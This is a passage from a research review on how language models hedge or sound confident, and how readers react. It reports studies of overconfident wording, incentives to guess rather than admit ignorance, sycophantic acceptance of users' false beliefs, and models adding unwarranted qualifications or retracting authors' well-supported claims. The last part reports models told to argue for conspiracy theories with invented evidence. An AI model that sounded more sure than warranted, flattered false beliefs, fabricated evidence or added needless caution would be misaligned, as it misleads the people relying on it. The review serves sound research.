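How faithful a model's wording appears also depends on how its internal confidence is estimated. Across whole reasoning texts, linguistic confidence had a correlation of 0.63 with estimates from token probabilities but only 0.10 with estimates from resampling. The higher correlation may be partly circular, because token probabilities depend on the words the model chose, and the rater judges linguistic confidence from those same words. On this evidence, good methods don't yet all measure the same "intrinsic confidence", so a claim that a model is faithful should name the estimate used.

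Gani and colleagues also tested how reasoning training affects faithfulness. They compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the results for graduate-level science questions, using the estimate based on hidden states and token probabilities.

| Model | Linguistic confidence | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
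| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

After the training, both models sounded far less sure, but their intrinsic confidence hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the models learned only to sound cautious. Faithfulness also fell on mathematics problems and when the researchers measured confidence by token probabilities alone.

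The scores are averages over the reasoning steps, so they don't show that the final answers became less faithful. Hesitant phrases can serve a purpose in the reasoning, as "Wait a minute" did in *Pushback in a Haystack*. A model that writes "Wait, let me check that" may be starting a check rather than expressing doubt about its last step, and a user who sees only the final answer won't see the phrase.

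The ordinary models' high scores are also less impressive than they look. Qwen2.5-7B was almost always confident and almost always sounded confident, so its wording could match its confidence closely without changing as its confidence changed. Gani and colleagues used a version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. On that version, a model whose confidence always stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 would score about 0.95 if its wording always conveyed a confidence of 0.8. Their scores for DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, which run from 0.65 to 0.79, are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones, and 0.5 is not the right baseline for them.

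The study gives firmer evidence that these models sound too sure on hard questions. DeepSeek-R1-8B solved 63% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and its average linguistic confidence was 0.83. On a set of very hard expert questions, it got 6% right, but its linguistic confidence fell only to 0.68.

### Should tone follow the model's own confidence?

Researchers disagree about what a model's tone should track. The disagreement is clearest when a model sincerely holds a false belief, a case that Yona and colleagues raised in 2024. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and it says so ten times out of ten, whether a question assumes the idea or asks about it directly.

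Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's tone should follow its own confidence, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Their main argument is that this goal is achievable, because a model's confidence is a fact about the model, which it can in principle learn to report. To report whether an answer is true, the model would also have to separate its true answers from its false ones, and current models do that only moderately well.

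Yona and colleagues also argue that faithful hedging is more useful than silence. Their simulation showed that a model that avoids errors by staying silent also loses many correct answers. A model that can hedge can offer its uncertain answers as possibilities worth checking. They compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, even though the doctor doesn't know everything.

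If a model's words should match its internal confidence, a model that is confident the Great Wall is visible from the Moon should say so firmly. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can fix them. Their position is consistent, but the person who asked is still told something false with confidence.

A model can get a perfect faithfulness score and still mislead readers. The score compares linguistic confidence, which is the probability a reader would give to a claim being true, with intrinsic confidence, which is how consistently the model repeats the claim. If a model repeats a group of claims 95% of the time but only 60% of them are true, perfect faithfulness would lead readers to give each claim a 95% chance of being true. They would avoid this mistake only if they took "I'm confident" to mean "I would say this again", and few people use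 the phrase that way.

Yona and colleagues limit their argument to factual questions with clear answers and exclude contested claims. Their argument therefore doesn't cover doubtful premises, where a model may repeat one side of a dispute only because its training text did.

### Should tone follow the chance of being right?

A reader usually wants to know how likely an answer is to be true. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as the goal in at least one of their definitions, where a model's expressed confidence should match its "actual reliability or correctness". (Elsewhere in the same paper, they define the goal as a match with internal certainty.)

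Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on popular science questions that it answers the same way every time. If it always answers that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, then by this standard it should say that the wall is "probably" visible. The answer is still wrong, but the reader has some warning.

Yona and colleagues made two objections to this view in 2024. The first is that a model that can't tell its true answers from its false ones would have to hedge them all equally, making its hedges useless. That would be a serious practical problem, but current models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so they could hedge some answers more than others.

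The second, less convincing objection is that hedging would misrepresent the model's inner state, which shows no doubt about the Great Wall. A person who learned that a fifth of their firmest beliefs about science were false would have good reason to become less sure of each one, and could honestly say "probably". The objection works only if confidence means how consistently the model repeats an answer, but a person's considered confidence also takes their track record into account.

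A harder problem is deciding which track record to use. The Great Wall claim belongs to several groups, and the model might be right about 80% of popular science claims, 90% of claims about China and 50% of claims about what astronauts can see. All three figures could be accurate, so the model's accuracy doesn't determine a single correct hedge.

### Should tone follow human conversation?

Ulmer and colleagues argue for "anthropomimetic uncertainty", meaning that models should imitate some of the ways people express doubt. People adjust their wording to what the listener knows, how serious a mistake would be and how much responsibility they are willing to take for a claim. When they are wrong, they lose more credibility if they were confident than if they hedged.

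Someone who had often read about the Great Wall but never checked might say, "I've read that you can see it from the Moon." The listener then knows where the belief comes from and has room to question it, even if the speaker has no doubts. A similar phrase from a model could help its reader more than a flat statement would. But a model may not be able to tell where it learned a claim, and in that case it would only be imitating a human habit.

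Copying other human habits would make a model's tone less informative. A model that copied people's polite hedging would soften its corrections when a professor stated a false premise, even if its internal confidence that the premise was false was high. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that soft corrections did not reliably change English and German speakers' minds. People also hedge more when the consequences are serious, such as a poor financial decision. If models did the same, a reader couldn't tell whether a hedge signaled weak evidence or high stakes.

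So human conversation is a better guide to how a model should word its doubt than to how much doubt it should express. This view can be combined with either of the others, because a model that has settled on 70% confidence still has to choose words that its reader will take to mean about 70%. Human usage is the only guide to which words those are.

### Two steps from evidence to tone

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, combines the first two goals. Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The first request concerns the step from evidence to confidence, and the second the step from confidence to words. The model that believes the wall is visible fails at the first step but succeeds at the second. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants,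 so it isn't evidence that Claude does either.

The most sensible approach to questions about doubtful premises is to assess separately whether a model's confidence matches the evidence and whether its words match its confidence. The second property, faithfulness, matters because a model's words can't reliably convey the evidence if they don't convey its own confidence. But even a perfect faithfulness score wouldn't show whether that confidence matches the evidence.

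Asking a model repeatedly whether a premise is true can help show why it accepted a false one. Suppose a model explains why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If it answers no whenever someone asks whether the wall is visible from there, it has the correct information but didn't use it in the explanation. Better checking and wording could fix that. If it answers yes every time, teaching it to express its confidence more faithfully would only make it repeat the error more firmly.

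## What else influences how much a model hedges?

A model's hedging also depends on how its developer trained it, what the user asks it to do and how the user words the request. The effect of the request is the best established, because researchers have varied the request while keeping the evidence the same. The research on training is older and less direct.

### Training on people's preferences

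After instruction tuning, developers usually train a chatbot on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject hedged replies, the chatbot may learn to avoid hedges even when uncertainty is warranted.

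Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this effect in models from 2023. They gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained an epistemic marker. When the prompt requested one, 65% did, but six of the nine models used significantly more boosters, which express certainty, than hedges. Answers with boosters were right only 53% of the time, though this was more often than answers with hedges (32%).

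Zhou and colleagues then compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on instructions used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. The Llama 2 chat models differed from their base models in the same way. To find out why, the researchers examined an open reward model and the human choices its developers had used to train it.

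| Type of reply | Average score from the reward model | Share of chosen replies with this marker | Share of rejected replies with this marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 4.03 | – | – |
| Booster | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The reward model penalized hedges heavily, but the people had shown only a slight dislike of them. If the data contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected replies, people chose a reply with a hedge about 47% of the time and a reply with a booster about 48% of the time. Reward models are usually trained so that a gap of g between two scores predicts odds of e^g to 1 that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies would predict odds of about 360 to 1, a far stronger preference than people showed. Either the reward model greatly exaggerated a small preference, or it reacted to something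 unusual about the test replies, which were all about capital cities.

People may have rejected replies that say "I'm not sure" because those replies were also vaguer or less accurate, so the human choices don't necessarily show what Zhou and colleagues call a bias against uncertainty. A better test would have people choose between replies that differ only in the hedge. There is good evidence that these models shifted from hedges to boosters after RLHF, but weaker evidence that human bias caused the shift.

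Studies have continued to find overconfidence, and *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats it as well established and cites this study. But later training doesn't always make hedging worse. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally improved the calibration of open models' hedges. Models also don't always sound less cautious than people. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that model-written texts had about twice the density of "performed" markers of hesitancy, which sound cautious without showing real grounds for doubt, compared with texts by human experts and non-experts. A model can therefore sound cautious in general and still state a wrong answer without hedging.

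### Tests that reward guessing

A second explanation is that developers measure progress with tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model trained to do well on such tests will learn to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

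Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses all 40, it can expect to get 10 right and 30 wrong. The table shows its expected score under three marking schemes.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 |
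| 1 point | 60 + 10 − 30 = 40 | 60 |
| 3 points | 60 + 10 − 90 = −20 | 60 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that admits ignorance scores lower on average than one that guesses, even though it makes no errors. This holds whenever a guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that a guess is right, the expected gain from guessing is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 3 points at 75%. (The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of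 ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing errors.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that an incentive exists. Its effect on real models depends on how closely developers train towards these tests, and Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which changing the marking scheme changed a model's behavior.

The argument also explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. A multiple-choice test records only the chosen option, so a model loses nothing by adding "probably". A grader who checks a written answer against the correct date would usually accept "It was probably 1961" too. Such tests discourage a model from withholding an answer. They give it no reason to hedge, but they often don't penalize a hedge attached to a definite answer. The preferences that Zhou and colleagues studied are more directly relevant to wording.

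### What the user asks the model to do

Depending on the request, the same model can add almost no caution to a text or a great deal. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all of which predate ChatGPT, so no chatbot had influenced their wording. The models saw one paragraph at a time, with a sentence describing where in the paper it came from.

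The researchers wanted to know whether the models added qualifications that the paragraph gave no grounds for. Another language model labeled each sentence of the rewrites and counted three kinds of unsupported qualification:

- a statement of what the results don't show, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that ...";
- a limitation or alternative explanation that the original doesn't mention;
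- a vague restriction, such as "in the evaluated settings".

This category is broader than hedging because it includes firm statements that the results don't establish something. To check the labels, the researchers planted sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. The labeling model recognized 97% of the unsupported qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences.

The table shows how many unsupported qualifications some of the models wrote per 100 words. The authors' own paragraphs contained 0.04.

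| Model | Asked only to polish the paragraph | Asked to make it hold up under peer review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

When asked to polish a text, every model hedged about as much as the original authors had. Asking the models to prepare the text for peer review changed little for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but GPT-6 Astra wrote about thirty times as many unsupported qualifications as it did when polishing. The increase across GPT versions may come partly from the test settings, because the researchers ran GPT-5.1 and later versions with high reasoning effort.

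To find out which part of the request mattered, Liao and colleagues tried nine versions of it on some of the models. They also tracked what happened to each of the authors' claims. A claim counted as softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or limited it to the settings tested, and as retracted if the rewrite said that it didn't hold or that the authors hadn't shown it. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

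| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% |
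| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

Merely mentioning a conference made little difference. Naming a reviewer's likely concerns led the models to add the most unsupported qualifications, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some. Asking for the best chance of acceptance had a much smaller effect, although the stakes for the author were the same. The models seem to respond more to the prospect of criticism than to the importance of the outcome.

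Requests that didn't mention a reviewer also had a large effect. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6 Astra wrote 0.61 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.77 for peer review in a test run at the same time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about as many for accuracy as for peer review. The last request in the table, which comes closest to asking for a tone that fits the evidence, lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate to 0.39, still far above the rate for polishing.

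These changes weren't necessarily mistakes, because a request to check claims should produce more caution if the claims are too strong. To find out whether they were, two doctoral students took the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns and separately compared them with the full papers, which the models hadn't seen. The following counts include only cases where the students agreed.

They found that GPT-6 Astra changed 48 of 58 claims, and they judged 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that the papers overstated or contradicted were warranted, and all 4 changes to well-supported claims were unnecessary. Of the 18 changes that both students called retractions, 13 were warranted and 1 was unnecessary. One unnecessary change was to the claim that one journal's summaries simplified the science more than others, which their readability scores confirmed.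 GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification was true but added nothing new for a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim. So GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at finding overstated claims, but it also added caution where the text didn't need any.

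This check covered few papers, but it casts some doubt on the automatic counts. The labeling model marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted. At least one of the two students called 28 of them retractions, and both agreed on only 18. The percentages of retracted claims in the table are therefore probably too high, though they can still show which requests had the largest effects.

Criticism had a stronger effect when it was explicit. In another experiment, each model reviewed the paragraph and then revised it to address the review. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 11% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18% and GPT-6 Astra 25%, by the automatic count. Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. The models had no new evidence about the research, only their own criticisms. In one case, the claim that a network "has better stability properties" became a statement that the authors did not claim this.

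AI graders might encourage this habit. Two AI reviewers gave higher scores to the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns than to the polished ones. When the researchers removed only the unsupported qualifications, overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. The cuts also shortened the texts by about a fifth, and scores fell more when the cuts were longer, so some of the drop may reflect lost content. By contrast, four doctoral students who read GPT-6 Astra's rewrites found the more qualified versions harder to read.

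If a developer used AI reviewers like these to train a model's scientific writing, the model would probably learn to add more qualifications. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined would have the opposite effect. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6 Astra, and Liao and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which part of its training is responsible.

### How the user words a belief

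The way users state their beliefs also influences a model. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed each of 3,458 false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 ways. They gave the resulting 65,702 statements to 18 open models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions.

After each statement, the researchers asked the model whether the true claim was right (is Paris the capital?) and whether the false one was (is London the capital?). A model accepted the user's belief if it said no to the true claim and yes to the false one, and rejected it if it said the opposite. The researchers left out all other combinations, along with any fact that the model got wrong before it saw the user's statement. The score is the share of the remaining cases in which the model accepted the belief.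 If a model accepted 30 beliefs, rejected 50 and gave inconsistent answers to 20, its score would be 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

Four of the phrasings differed clearly from the rest across the 18 models:

| Phrasing | Example | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Remember that London is the capital of France. | Higher |
| Appeal to authority | According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London. | Higher |
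| Emotional appeal | Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France! | Higher |
| Weak commitment | The capital of France might be London. | Lower |

The false claim was the same in every version, so the wording must have caused the difference. The effect of authority fits the finding about textbooks in *Pushback in a Haystack*. An angry demand to accept the false claim also made the models more likely to agree, even though such a demand is no evidence for it.

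The size of the problem is harder to judge. A model that reads "Remember that London is the capital of France" may treat it as an instruction to play along, in which case its answers don't show that it was persuaded. Instruction-tuned models mostly accepted fewer false beliefs than base models. Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer than smaller ones, but the Qwen3 models accepted many at every size. Du and colleagues also measured acceptance rather than hedging, and they left out inconsistent answers, which excluded many of the cases in which a model might have been wavering.

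A theory of conversation may explain why models go along with users at all. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister," most people accept that the colleague has a sister, even if they had never heard of her. Linguists call this accommodation. It saves time because people don't have to question every assumption. People balance it with epistemic vigilance, which means watching for false claims and unreliable speakers. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses these two ideas to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. On this account, a model may accept a false premise because it treats the premise as background to the conversation, even if it has the knowledge to reject the premise.

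The theory fits the finding that models refute a false statement more readily when someone asks whether it is true than when a student mentions it in passing. The results from Du and colleagues are only weak evidence against it. Phrasings that presupposed the false claim weren't among the most persuasive, but the researchers then asked directly about the claim, so it was no longer in the background when the model answered. A fairer test would ask about something else and check whether the answer relied on the false claim.

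A model also has to work out which assumptions are false, so too little vigilance can't be the whole explanation. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu et al., 2026) studied patients' questions about cancer and concluded that prompting alone was not a reliable remedy. Prompting led to false alarms on 41% of questions that had no false presupposition, and to a 10% relative drop in performance on other medical tests.

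Models may also adjust their replies to their assumptions about what the user wants. *Social Priors* (2026) describes another 2026 study, led by Cheng, that asked models for their assumptions about the user and then measured how sycophantic their replies were. The more a model assumed that the user wanted emotional support, the more its reply validated the user, with a correlation of 0.62. Changing the model's internal representation of these assumptions also made its replies more or less sycophantic, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation.

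But the link doesn't hold for every model. *Social Priors* repeated the measurement with 300 requests for advice and found a correlation of −0.02 in a version of the model shaped by antisocial descriptions of AI users. How much that version validated users depended more on whether it believed they were right (0.35). Validation is also broader than agreement on facts, since a reply can comfort someone and still tell them they are mistaken. These results make it plausible that assumptions about users affect hedging, but neither study measured that directly.

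### Whether the model can choose the right word

Some models may hedge badly because they are poor at choosing words that express uncertainty. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this with short stories that required no outside knowledge. In one, someone hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. The toy "must" be in the blue box if the story rules out the other two, but "may" be there if the story rules out only the red one. The researchers wrote 150 such stories, each with one version that called for "must" or "have to" and another that called for "may" or "might".

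They tested eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. The table gives the results for five of them. A model got a pair right only if it chose correctly in both versions.

| Model | Single answers right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

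A model that always chose "must" would get half the single answers right but none of the pairs. Qwen2-7B came very close to those scores, which imply that it got exactly one answer right in about 98% of pairs. It therefore almost always used the same kind of word, whether or not the story settled the matter. Across all four generations of models, accuracy was higher when the right answer was "must" than when it was "may". If a model can't reliably choose "may" for a toy in one of two boxes, its confident tone is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is.

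Choosing between "know", "believe" and "doubt" was harder. In these stories, one character moves an object without another character knowing, and the model had to pick the verb that suited each of eight statements about where the object was or where a character thought it was. The small models were right 36% to 57% of the time and the large ones 61% to 73%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The models did much better on statements of fact than on statements about beliefs. No model got all eight statements right in more than 5.6% of cases.

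Li and colleagues conclude that models may express uncertainty badly partly because they don't fully understand what these words mean. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it. A model could also choose "must" because it lost track of which boxes the story had ruled out, which would be a mistake in reasoning rather than vocabulary. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* uses a design that could help separate these explanations. It gives models similar controlled stories and compares their wording with their certainty ratings from 1 to 5 and their willingness to say "I don't know." If a model gives a low certainty rating but still writes "is", it has detected the uncertainty but not expressed it in its wording.

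Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adults scored 97% to 100% on a similar task, but they didn't test people on the stories used in their own study. All eight models they tested are more than two years old, and the larger ones were already much better at choosing between "must" and "may". GPT-5.4 did very well when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues asked it to match likelihood phrases to known probabilities. Poor command of hedging words is therefore a plausible cause of bad hedging in small models, but an unlikely one in the most capable models of 2026.

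## How does a model's tone change what readers believe?

Readers trust a hedged answer much less than an unhedged one, and they tend to take a plain statement as a sign that the model is sure. In their 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues measured how many people would rely on an answer, depending on how it began. These are some of the results:

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
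| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had about 25 responses. Small differences between phrases could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "I'm not sure" and "I'm sure" is far too large to be.

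Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test on people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each of those three languages. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", followed by only the first words of an AI model's answer. They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Because the answer was missing, they had little besides the tone of those words to judge by.

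People relied on answers with boosters such as "certainly" about two-thirds of the time, and they tended to rely even more on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is". A model can therefore sound certain without using a booster. Sadi and colleagues found no hedge in three-quarters of models' wrong answers, so readers would probably have trusted many of them.

To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on boosters by the rate at which a model's answers with boosters were wrong. The table gives their figures for GPT-4o.

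| Language | People relied on boosters | Answers with boosters that were wrong | Relied on and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column covers only answers with boosters, so it doesn't measure the overall risk in each language. Most of the markers GPT-4o used in Japanese were hedges, but they gave less protection there because the same bilingual people relied more on answers with any marker, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as less certain than speakers of other languages did, which seems to conflict with this. Both results could be right if hedging is so normal in Japanese that readers notice the uncertainty but don't take it as a reason to check the answer.

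### Hedges in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) added hedges to complete answers in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, and half of them were wrong.

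In the control group, every answer began with "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
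|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

(These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the overall rates aren't exact averages of the two columns before them.)

First-person hedges made people more accurate, although on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who never saw its answers. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges helped anyway because people trusted this search engine far more than its accuracy justified, so any reason for doubt was useful. The hedges also led some people to check. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the internet when the answer had a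 hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the control group in agreement and accuracy, but the two hedging groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure. On individual answers, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with 79.5% to 73.4% for first-person hedges.

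The two groups did differ in their willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones, compared with 3.25 in the control group. First-person hedges may have made people doubt the whole system, while impersonal hedges made them doubt the particular answer. If so, impersonal hedges are more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. People might also dislike them less, which would give developers less reason to train hedging out of their models.

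### Confidence that readers can't see

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each judged 40 answers. In the first experiment, they read the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which readers couldn't see.

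| Model and questions | AUROC of token probabilities | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers. On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. This is partly because the researchers chose questions with a wide range of token probabilities, which lowered the models' accuracy to between 50% and 63%. People used to a more reliable chatbot would guess too high.

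In a second experiment, the researchers varied both the tone and the length of the explanations. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's token probabilities. Readers' confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty, and it also rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

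Longer explanations didn't help readers spot mistakes. Readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Length therefore acts much like a booster, since a model can make a wrong answer more believable by explaining it at greater length in the same tone.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose tone matches its confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" with a low token probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. The simulation may understate the benefit, because no participant used a model that always matched its tone to its confidence, so they had no chance to learn that the tone was reliable.

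Even in the matched subset, people's own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could search for a better answer. Readers can learn from a hedge that they should check something, but this improves their decisions only if they have a way to check.

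### A confident case for a conspiracy theory

Readers can't use tone to spot a falsehood if a model argues for it as confidently as it would for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, created this situation in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

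The two sets of instructions differed only in which side the model was told to take. Both told it to argue as a confident expert, and in three of the four studies both allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check of participants' theories rated 91% of them false and 2% true. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
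|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. For both versions of GPT-4o, the difference could be due to chance, and the later models differed in which side they argued more effectively. Costello and colleagues suggest that people can't check facts during a conversation, so an invented fact persuades them about as well as a real one. One participant was 49% sure that the government controls people's behavior with "chemtrails", the white trails that aircraft leave in the sky. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

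That participant was an extreme case, but on average, corrections also left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. Large changes of mind were also more common when the model argued for the truth. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

Participants nevertheless preferred the model that promoted the conspiracy. In the first study, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theory. They also said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. They thought the two were about equally biased. The second study had similar results. (One sentence about all four studies combined reports higher ratings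 for the model that argued against the theory. It contradicts the paper's abstract and discussion, so it is probably a mistake.)

According to the researchers, the participants already half believed these theories, so a model that argued for the theories was agreeing with them, while one that argued against the theories was challenging their judgment. Users' ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a model is telling the truth. Explicit refutation, which worked best on English and German speakers in *Pushback in a Haystack*, may also make users like a model less.

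In the third study, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy fell from 23% to 6%, and the average increase in belief dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its case against the theory remained about as persuasive as before. Part of the change came from the 15% of conversations in which the model, despite its instructions, didn't try to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it while presenting accurate facts.

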